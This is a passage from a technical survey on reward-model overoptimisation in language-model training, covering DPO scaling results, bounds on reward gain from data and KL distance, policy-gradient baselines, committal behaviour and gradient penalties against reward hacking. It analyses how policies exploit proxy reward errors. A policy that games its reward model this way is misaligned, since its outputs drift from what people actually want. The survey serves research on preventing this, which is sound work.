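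$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training on this loss needs only the recorded comparisons. Because there is no separate proxy reward model, overoptimisation in the strict sense is hard to define, but quality can still fall as the policy moves away from its starting point.

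Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such a fall in DPO and in IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 then chose between the policy's summary and the one in the dataset, shown in random order. They used the policy's win rate in place of the gold score.

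Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. With weak penalties, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting policy and had the lowest win rate. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for summary length changed the win rate at a given KL distance but did not prevent the decline.

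Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, did about as well. The results therefore support plotting quality against the square root of KL, but don't show which of the two formulas is right. The win rates are also imprecise, because with 256 posts a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

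Rafailov and colleagues explain why quality can fall even without a reward model by noting that the comparisons leave the probabilities of other answers almost unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each answer winning once. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy raises or lowers the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. The policy can do this by splitting all the probability between them, or by giving nearly all of it to the third answer, which appears in neither comparison. In a small simulated language task with a single comparison, all three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

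*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a gold reward model as the judge. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on summaries under a weak penalty, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The paper's method, which gives more weight to comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write, avoided this decline and stayed much closer to the starting policy than the others. Under a stronger penalty, it moved further than the others but still won more often, so a small KL distance does not always mean better training.

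Sampling new answers during training improves performance but does not stop it from eventually falling. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared methods that keep sampling from the current policy with methods that use a fixed dataset, on four preference datasets. Performance rose and then fell as KL distance increased for both, but the methods that kept sampling generally performed better at the same distance and had higher peaks.

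### How much true reward a given amount of data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied one. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL distance that the policy may use and $M$ is the number of comparisons. A policy that may not move far gains little from more data, and a reward model with little data can't make good use of more optimisation.

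Their proof concerns a simplified problem. A large pool contains possible answers whose true rewards are independent normal draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability $p$. Someone chooses $M$ pairs of answers without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and records which answer in each pair is preferred. A policy then uses these records to choose a relevant answer, staying on average within KL distance $K$ of a starting policy that ignores rewards. Let $\Delta$ be the expected true reward of its choice minus $\mu$. The theorem states that

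$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives one limit from the KL distance and another from the data.

**The limit from KL distance.** For any quantity $f$, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL distance from the old distribution plus $\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^{f}]$. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. The starting policy ignores rewards, so its choice has the reward of a random normal draw, for which the average of $e^{f}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The inequality then becomes $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, or

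$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

**The limit from data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The records contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still $\mu$ and choosing it brings no expected gain. The policy therefore can't gain more than $Z$, the lead over $\mu$ of the best answer that is both relevant and in the records (or zero if there is none above $\mu$), averaged over all cases. On average, at most $2pM$ answers qualify. Since $e^{tZ}$ is no larger than 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those answers, its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so taking logarithms gives

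$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits apply, so the effective limit is the smaller of the two.

Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large $K$ and $M$, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this upper bound, even when the labels are noisy. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once, so 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers. The policy then draws a random subset of the relevant ones, as large as the KL distance allows, and picks the highest-ranked.

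In the theorem, true reward levels off at a ceiling and does not fall afterwards. The proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers true reward on average. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed can happen only when the reward model's scores differ from these expected values.

### Testing the formula

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues took prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled them in 300 pairs. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these labelled pairs. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they selected answers by best-of-$n$ and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$. They repeated the analysis with the KL-penalised optimum, which they approximated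 by reweighting the same answers by proxy score.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gold score that each formula explains, for four of the ten settings. Each formula has two adjustable constants.

| Proxy size, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
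| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The case for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies but showed no significant difference for the smallest. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$ deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its range.

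Either way, extra data buys little. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ and the KL distance is not the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 30{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{10.31}} \approx 1.11.$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by about 11%, and increasing it again to 3 million adds only another 9%. Doubling the gain from 30,000 comparisons would take $30{,}000^4$, or about $8\times10^{17}$. By the same formula, ten times as many comparisons can support optimisation to a KL distance larger by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, which for best-of-$n$ means sampling ten times as many answers.

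The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the explanation in the proof. In the proof, comparisons give no information about answers outside the records, but the experiment used new answers to new prompts, where a real reward model does well only by generalising. The factor $p$ represents this generalisation very loosely. Each proxy was also trained for one pass through its data in batches of 600, so the numbers of updates and prompts increased with the number of comparisons, from one update and two prompts for the smallest dataset to 500 updates and 1,000 prompts for the largest. Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy against these proxies, so it is still unknown whether PPO or any other policy-gradient method follows the same formula.

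### Steps, KL distance and proxy score can rank optimisers differently

Suppose two optimisers follow exactly the same curve, $R = d\,(1 - 0.4\log d)$, but one moves twice as fast. The slower one increases $d$ by 0.01 per step and the faster one by 0.02. (A constant rate matches Gao and colleagues' finding that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.)

| Training steps | Slower optimiser: $d$ | Slower optimiser: gold score | Faster optimiser: $d$ | Faster optimiser: gold score |
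|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.45 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 600 | 6 | 1.70 | 12 | 0.07 |

The faster optimiser looks better than the slower one after 200 steps and much worse after 600, but the two perform the same at equal KL distance. A method that reduces gradient variance can look like the faster optimiser, so a comparison at a fixed number of steps can't show whether it changes the relation between proxy and true reward or only how quickly training follows the same curve.

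Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give a real example in which the ranking of two judge models depends on when training stops. They trained policies to write stories, using a version of DPO that keeps sampling new answers. Judge models that reason in writing before giving a verdict chose the better story in each pair, and a separate 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that they had trained for the task, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge, the peak was lower, but the rating at step 460 was higher, at 542.

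Comparing methods at equal KL distance corrects for differences in speed, but *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that policies at the same KL distance can behave very differently, and that the distance is hard to estimate from a limited sample. In its experiments, answer length varied widely without a matching change in estimated KL. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, though it gives clean trends within one method.

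Raychev and colleagues' test of the penalty in DPO shows why KL distance is still worth recording. The peak gold rating was 1,122 with the weakest penalty and 357 with the strongest, but most of this difference could come from how far each policy had moved, rather than from any harm done by the penalty. The policy with the strongest penalty had barely moved, with a recorded KL of 0.06 at its peak, against 0.89 for the policy with the weakest. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL values, so they did not try to work out the gold rating at equal distance.

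Comparing policies at equal proxy score shows how much of the gain in proxy score reflects a real gain in quality. By this measure, Gao and colleagues' KL penalty looks harmful, because a penalised policy needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score. At equal KL, the penalty makes no difference. Late in a long run, it looks protective because the policy stops changing before the gold score falls far. But proxy scores are comparable only between runs that use the same reward model, and DPO on a fixed dataset has no separate proxy score.

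## What variance reduction changes in a policy update

Lower gradient variance may change more than the speed of training, depending on what happens in individual updates. Most methods for language models reduce the variance by subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward, so each sampled answer contributes $(r_\phi(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the update.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected update alone

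The baseline's average contribution is zero because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step takes $b$ outside the sum, so $b$ must have the same value whichever answer the policy draws. It may depend on the prompt, the current parameters or the rewards of other, independently drawn answers. If it depends on the answer it is applied to, the estimate can become biased, meaning its average over possible samples no longer equals the gradient of the expected proxy reward. This statistical bias is separate from a reward model's bias towards, say, long answers, which still affects the policy in full when the estimator is unbiased.

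Baselines differ in how much noise they remove. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the one with the lowest variance,

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]},$$

which is an average reward that gives more weight to answers with large gradients. Most methods use something closer to the plain average, which is much easier to estimate.

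### Two answers, one of them overrated

A policy has two possible answers to a prompt, each with its own logit and a probability of one half. The first answer has a proxy reward of 1 and the second has a proxy reward of 0.9. The derivative of the drawn answer's log probability with respect to the first logit is 0.5 when the policy draws the first answer and −0.5 when it draws the second.

With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, drawing the first answer raises the first logit by $1\times0.5=0.5$, and drawing the second lowers it by $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, so the average step is 0.025. With a baseline of 0.95, drawing the first answer changes the logit by $0.05\times0.5=0.025$, and drawing the second changes it by $(-0.05)\times(-0.5)=0.025$. The average step is still 0.025, but the step is now the same whichever answer is drawn.

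If people would rate the second answer 1 and the first 0.9, the logit should fall by 0.025 on average. With the baseline, every step raises it by 0.025 instead. Without the baseline, half of the single-answer steps lower the logit, but the steps that raise it are slightly larger, so it still rises on average. Increasing the batch size has the same effect as the baseline, but more gradually. Without a baseline, 38% of batches of 10 answers move the logit in the right direction, compared with 31% of batches of 100 and 5% of batches of 1,000.

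Variance reduction therefore removes the sampling noise that sometimes hid the reward model's fixed error, but not the error itself. A baseline does remove one kind of fixed error, an offset shared by all answers to a prompt, but that offset never affected the average update. If the reward model added 10 to both scores, the steps without a baseline would be +5.5 and −5.45, which still average 0.025. Raising the baseline to 10.95 would make both steps 0.025 again.

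A baseline must not depend on the sampled answer, so it cannot cancel noise that arises anew each time an answer is scored. Only averaging reduces that noise.

### Baselines computed from rewards

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the simplest practical baseline, the average of all rewards so far in training:

$$b_{\mathrm{MA}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} r_\phi(x^s,y^s),$$

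where $S$ is the number of training steps. If it includes only earlier steps, it does not depend on the current answer, so it adds no bias. However, it is the same for every prompt. If answers to a hard prompt average 0.2 and answers to an easy one average 0.8, a baseline of 0.5 makes nearly every answer to the easy prompt look good and nearly every answer to the hard one look bad. The average update is still correct, but much of the noise remains.

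Drawing several answers to each prompt solves this problem. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws $k$ answers and compares each with the average of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r_\phi(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_\phi(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient estimator. Lambert notes that leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) proves more generally that a separate baseline for each answer adds no bias if it is independent of that answer's reward.

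Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares answers to the same prompt, but its average includes the answer itself. The original version then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a version without that division, in which the advantage is

$$A_i = r_\phi(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_\phi(x,y_j) = \frac{N-1}{N}\Big[r_\phi(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_\phi(x,y_j)\Big].$$

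The bracket on the right is the leave-one-out advantage. Including the answer's own reward in the baseline therefore biases the size of the expected gradient but not its direction. It multiplies the gradient by $(N-1)/N$, or 7/8 for groups of eight. A slightly higher learning rate would compensate exactly.

ReMax, introduced by Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, uses the reward of the greedy answer, which the policy produces by always choosing the most probable next token:

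$$A = r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y_{\mathrm{greedy}}).$$

The greedy answer depends only on the prompt and the policy, so this estimate is unbiased too. Computing it requires one extra answer per prompt. It removes less noise when the greedy answer scores far above or below the average. These baselines also combine easily with other parts of an algorithm. For example, *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the ReMax advantage in an objective with PPO's probability ratios, and Lambert points out that RLOO's advantage would work with PPO's limit on each update.

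In the two-answer example, these methods give the following steps for the first logit. The step for the greedy baseline applies when the first answer is the greedy one.

| Baseline | Sampled answers per update | Possible steps | Average step | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +0.5 or −0.45 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Fixed at 0.95 | 1 | +0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Greedy answer | 1 | 0 or +0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
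| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 or +0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Group mean | 2 | 0 or +0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

Without a baseline, nearly half of the policy's movement is towards the answer that the reward model scores lower. With any of the baselines, the policy either does not change or moves towards the higher-scoring answer.

### Learned critics

PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, also called a value model. This is a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far, and it lets the algorithm give each token its own advantage. Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward at that token, which is zero until the last one if the KL penalty is left aside. The critic's prediction changes after each token by

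$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $V$ set to zero after the last token. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these changes, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage estimate is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then an ordinary baseline, and even a poor one adds no bias. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is just the change in the critic's prediction after the current token. This has less variance because it doesn't depend on the tokens the policy samples later, but any error in the critic can bias the gradient estimate.

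For example, if a critic predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.9 after it, and the finished answer scores 0.5, the token's advantage is +0.3 with $\lambda=0$ but −0.1 with $\lambda=1$. If the critic is wrong about this kind of token in the same way each time, training at $\lambda=0$ will keep making the token more likely even though the reward model does not score the answers highly. In this case, variance reduction adds the critic's fixed error to the reward model's error.

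Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on chat data, at $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The proxy reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the unbiased setting with the highest variance, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They argue that variance is a smaller problem for language models than for policies trained from scratch, because a pretrained model already gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step. They also report that PPO's limit on updates affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that removing it did no harm, which they take as further evidence that large, damaging updates are rare. The test measured only the proxy reward, so it doesn't show whether the critic's errors made overoptimisation better or worse.

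Training a critic also takes a lot of memory. Li and colleagues estimate that the critic and its training components take up 46% of the GPU memory when PPO trains a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Correcting the gradient with an earlier one

Another approach, which works with or without a baseline, reuses an accurate gradient from an earlier policy. Papini, Binaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, adapted it from SVRG, a method for supervised learning. The algorithm saves a snapshot of the parameters, $\tilde\theta$, and estimates the gradient there from a large batch of $N$ samples. For the next several updates it draws small batches of $B$ samples from the current policy and estimates only how the gradient has changed since the snapshot:

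$$v_t = \hat\nabla_N J(\tilde\theta) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[g(y_i\mid\theta_t)-\omega_i\,g(y_i\mid\tilde\theta)\big], \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $g(y\mid\theta)$ is the gradient estimate from a single sample. When the two policies are close, the two terms in the bracket are similar and most of their noise cancels. The weights $\omega_i$ are necessary because the samples come from the current policy, not the snapshot. With the weights, the last term averages to the snapshot's gradient and cancels it, so the estimate is unbiased. Leaving out the weights adds bias. Rescaling them to sum to 1, which is common, also adds bias but can lower the variance.

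Papini and colleagues used $N=100$ and $B=10$ on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and their method generally learned faster than an ordinary policy gradient. The weights would be a bigger problem for long text. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more likely under the snapshot than under the current policy, the weight of the whole answer is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145.

### Larger steps and Adam

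Two estimators with the same expected gradient can still produce different policies after the same number of steps. One reason is that less noise allows a higher learning rate. Chung and colleagues start from a standard result in optimisation theory. If the gradient of the average reward $J$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, a step with learning rate $\alpha$ and gradient estimate $g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})]-J(\theta_t) \ge \Big(\alpha-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}[g].$$

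The first term is the progress from following the expected gradient, and the second is the cost of noise. The learning rate that maximises the guaranteed progress is

$$\alpha^\star = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2+\mathrm{Var}[g]}.$$

In the two-answer example without a baseline, the standard deviation of a step is 19 times its average, so the variance is 361 times the squared average. A baseline of 0.95 removes all of this variance and makes both $\alpha^\star$ and the guaranteed progress per step 362 times larger. But $J$ is the average proxy reward, so when the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, the policy moves faster towards the worse one.

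Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, increases the speed even if nobody touches the learning rate. Papini and colleagues describe it as setting a separate learning rate for each parameter from a running estimate of the gradient's variance. More exactly, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \alpha\,\frac{\text{average of } g}{\sqrt{\text{average of } g^2}}.$$

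Without a baseline, the two possible steps in the example have a root-mean-square size of 0.476, so Adam's average movement is $0.025/0.476$, or about 5% of $\alpha$ per update. With a baseline of 0.95, the ratio is 1, so the policy moves 19 times as far per update in the same wrong direction at the same learning rate. This calculation assumes the policy stays fixed while Adam's running averages settle. Adam also cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so the $(N-1)/N$ shrinkage from using the group mean as the baseline has almost no effect.

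### Committal behaviour

A baseline also determines whether drawing an answer makes it more likely. In the two-answer example without a baseline, drawing either answer raises its probability. If the policy happens to draw one answer several times early on, it becomes more likely to draw that answer again, and each further draw strengthens the preference. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline has the opposite effect, because most drawn answers then have rewards below it and become less likely.

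To separate this effect from variance, they compared the baselines $b^*+\epsilon$ and $b^*-\epsilon$, which give the same variance because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at $b^*$. They tested both on a three-action bandit, a problem in which each action brings a reward and has no further consequences. The rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially put about 88% of its probability on the worst action and 0.6% on the best.

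They trained the policy with the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient to allow for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. In this problem, drawing action $a$ changes its logit by

$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)},$$

so rare actions get very large updates. With $\epsilon=-1/2$, the 15 runs quickly settled on a single action, and in some it was the one worth 0.7. With $\epsilon=+1/2$, all 15 reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. The minimum-variance baseline itself led some runs to the wrong action.

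Chung and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action with positive probability, whereas another baseline with a larger variance leads to the best action with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can be below 0.7, in which case each draw of the second-best action makes that action more likely. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, drawing the best action makes it more likely and drawing any other action makes that action less likely, so every update favors the best action.

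Higher learning rates make committal behaviour worse. In a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the share of 100 runs that got stuck on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% and then 22% as the step size increased. Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated four-room building with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With low baselines, the policy's choices became predictable early and it often settled on a poor route, while with high baselines it explored for longer and earned more reward.

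### How fast a policy can commit

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, measure committal behaviour by asking what would happen if the policy drew the same action $a$ at every step. The committal rate of an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$\kappa(\mathcal{A},a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\ t^\alpha\big[1-\pi_t(a)\big]<\infty\Big\}.$$

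If the probability of all other actions falls like $1/t^2$, the rate is 2. If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite.

A rate of 1 is the dividing line. Suppose the other actions have a combined probability of $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$. The chance that the policy never draws any of them is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\Big)=\frac12,$$

so half of such runs would never discover a better action. If the combined probability is $1/(t+1)$, the chance of missing them all for $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, which goes to zero. The policy will eventually try something else.

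With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate. Using the policy's current average reward as the baseline lowers the rate to 1, because the sampled action's advantage gets smaller as the policy approaches certainty. Mei and colleagues prove that, with this baseline, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 and its expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The updates have unbounded variance with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't explain the difference.

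The theorem also covers fresh noise in the rewards, but then the learning rate must depend on the true average rewards, which nobody knows in practice. Convergence can also be very slow. In a simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The best action's observed reward was either −2.03 or 3.97, with equal probability, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best action. The policy stayed near that action for about 8 million steps before moving to the best one.

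These results all assume correct rewards, and the proofs by Chung and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues apply to bandits or similarly small problems. These proofs use the natural policy gradient with separate action probabilities, while language models usually train with Adam and shared parameters. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient eventually converges in the two-action problem, but in experiments a low baseline could leave the policy stuck for a long time. The exact rates and failure probabilities therefore shouldn't be applied to language models.

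With an imperfect reward model, the sign of the advantage still determines what a draw reinforces, because this follows from the update formula. The convergence proofs also do not assume that the rewards are true. With a fixed proxy reward, the same theorem guarantees convergence to the answer with the highest proxy reward, even if that answer owes its score to an error. Without a baseline, a policy may by luck commit to a better answer that the reward model underrates. It may equally well commit to an answer that is poor by both the true and the proxy reward, so committal behaviour does not reliably protect against errors in the reward model.

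### Does gradient noise protect against reward errors?

Noise might still help more systematically if reward-model errors tend to form narrow peaks, because a noisy policy has trouble staying on them. Suppose the proxy reward has one peak of height $1-50x^2$ and another of height $0.95-0.5x^2$, where $x$ is a parameter's distance from the top. If noise moves the parameter with a standard deviation of 0.1, the narrow peak yields 0.5 on average and the wide one 0.945. If variance reduction cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, the averages become 0.995 and 0.95, so the narrow peak now yields more. When the narrow peak is a scoring error, the larger noise protects true quality by making the wide peak more rewarding on average.

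*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the closest support for this idea. The paper's argument is that similar answers should have similar true rewards. If the reward model gives two nearby answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Let the true rewards of two answers within distance $\delta$ differ by at most $\ell$, and let $P$ be the probability that the policy draws two such answers whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K>\ell$. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

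$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(\ell)\big)^2 P.$$

With $K=2$, $\ell=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013. The paper links this to training by proving that a policy at a flat maximum, where small parameter changes barely lower the proxy reward, rarely samples such pairs. The proof requires continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it does not directly apply to language models, which choose discrete tokens.

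The paper's experiments link flatness with accurate rewards. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and the proxy was checked against a larger gold model. After each reset of the KL reference, the size of the gradient jumped and then fell, and the sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's loss fell with it. The paper also tests a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. On general instructions, with a learned reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 59.2% with this penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

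This is evidence for penalising large gradients but not for keeping noisy ones. The expected squared size of a sampled gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2+\mathrm{Var}[g],$$

so a penalty on the size of a sampled gradient discourages noise along with steep slopes. The paper does attribute the benefit of resets to an implicit form of the same penalty in stochastic gradient descent, but it never varied the batch size or added noise to test whether noise was responsible.

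One of the paper's side experiments changed the noise indirectly. The gradient penalty requires a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters, which the paper normally computes from the answers already sampled. Drawing new answers for it is more correct in principle but makes the estimate noisier. Using new answers lowered the win rate at three of four penalty strengths, in one case from 58.4% to 49.3%, and raised it from 48.7% to 53.0% at the weakest. The paper attributes the worse policies to the extra variance. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that noise helps, because the experiment used a single random seed and changed the estimator's bias as well as its noise.

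Noise may also not help against the most common reward errors. According to the paper, its method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, though none appeared in its experiments. A reward model that overrates length across thousands of prompts has roughly this kind of error, because its score changes smoothly over a wide range of answers and has no narrow peak that noise could move the policy away from.

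A direct test would be to train policies against the same flawed reward model, varying the gradient noise but not the expected gradient, and compare their gold scores at equal KL distance. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Ahmadian and colleagues varied the gradient variance but say they did not study overoptimisation.

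## Why learning slows near the highest-scoring answers

Policy-gradient training slows down, even without gradient noise, when the policy's answers to a prompt have nearly the same score. This happens near the top of the reward scale, once most answers score well. The slowdown might therefore seem to give some protection against overfitting to score differences among the highest-scoring answers, where the reward model is least reliable.

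### Answers that score alike

As before, an answer's logit changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r_\phi(y)-\bar r)$ when answers share no features. With a learning rate of 1, the average proxy reward $\bar r$ then rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r_\phi(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r_\phi(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r_\phi).$$

The average proxy reward therefore can't rise faster than the reward variance. If two equally likely answers score 0 and 1, their logits move at a rate of 0.25. If they score 0.50 and 0.51, the rate is 0.0025, although the reward model ranks them in the same order.

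Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a similar limit for networks that write one token at a time. For a single prompt,

$$\|\nabla_\theta \bar r\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward}\big)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A policy whose answers are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose answers are all equally good.

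Adam does not solve this problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch. Prompts with varied scores still dominate the update, and those with uniform scores contribute almost nothing.

Razin and colleagues (2024) looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5. In three of the datasets, the starting policy scored poorly on many prompts, with almost no variation in reward. For one of these, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under PPO but 0.05 under imitation training. Imitation training can help because it shows the policy answers that it rarely produces. On some datasets, a short round of imitation on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after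 imitation on all the prompts.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A small gradient at the start does not prove that learning will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when reward variance is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

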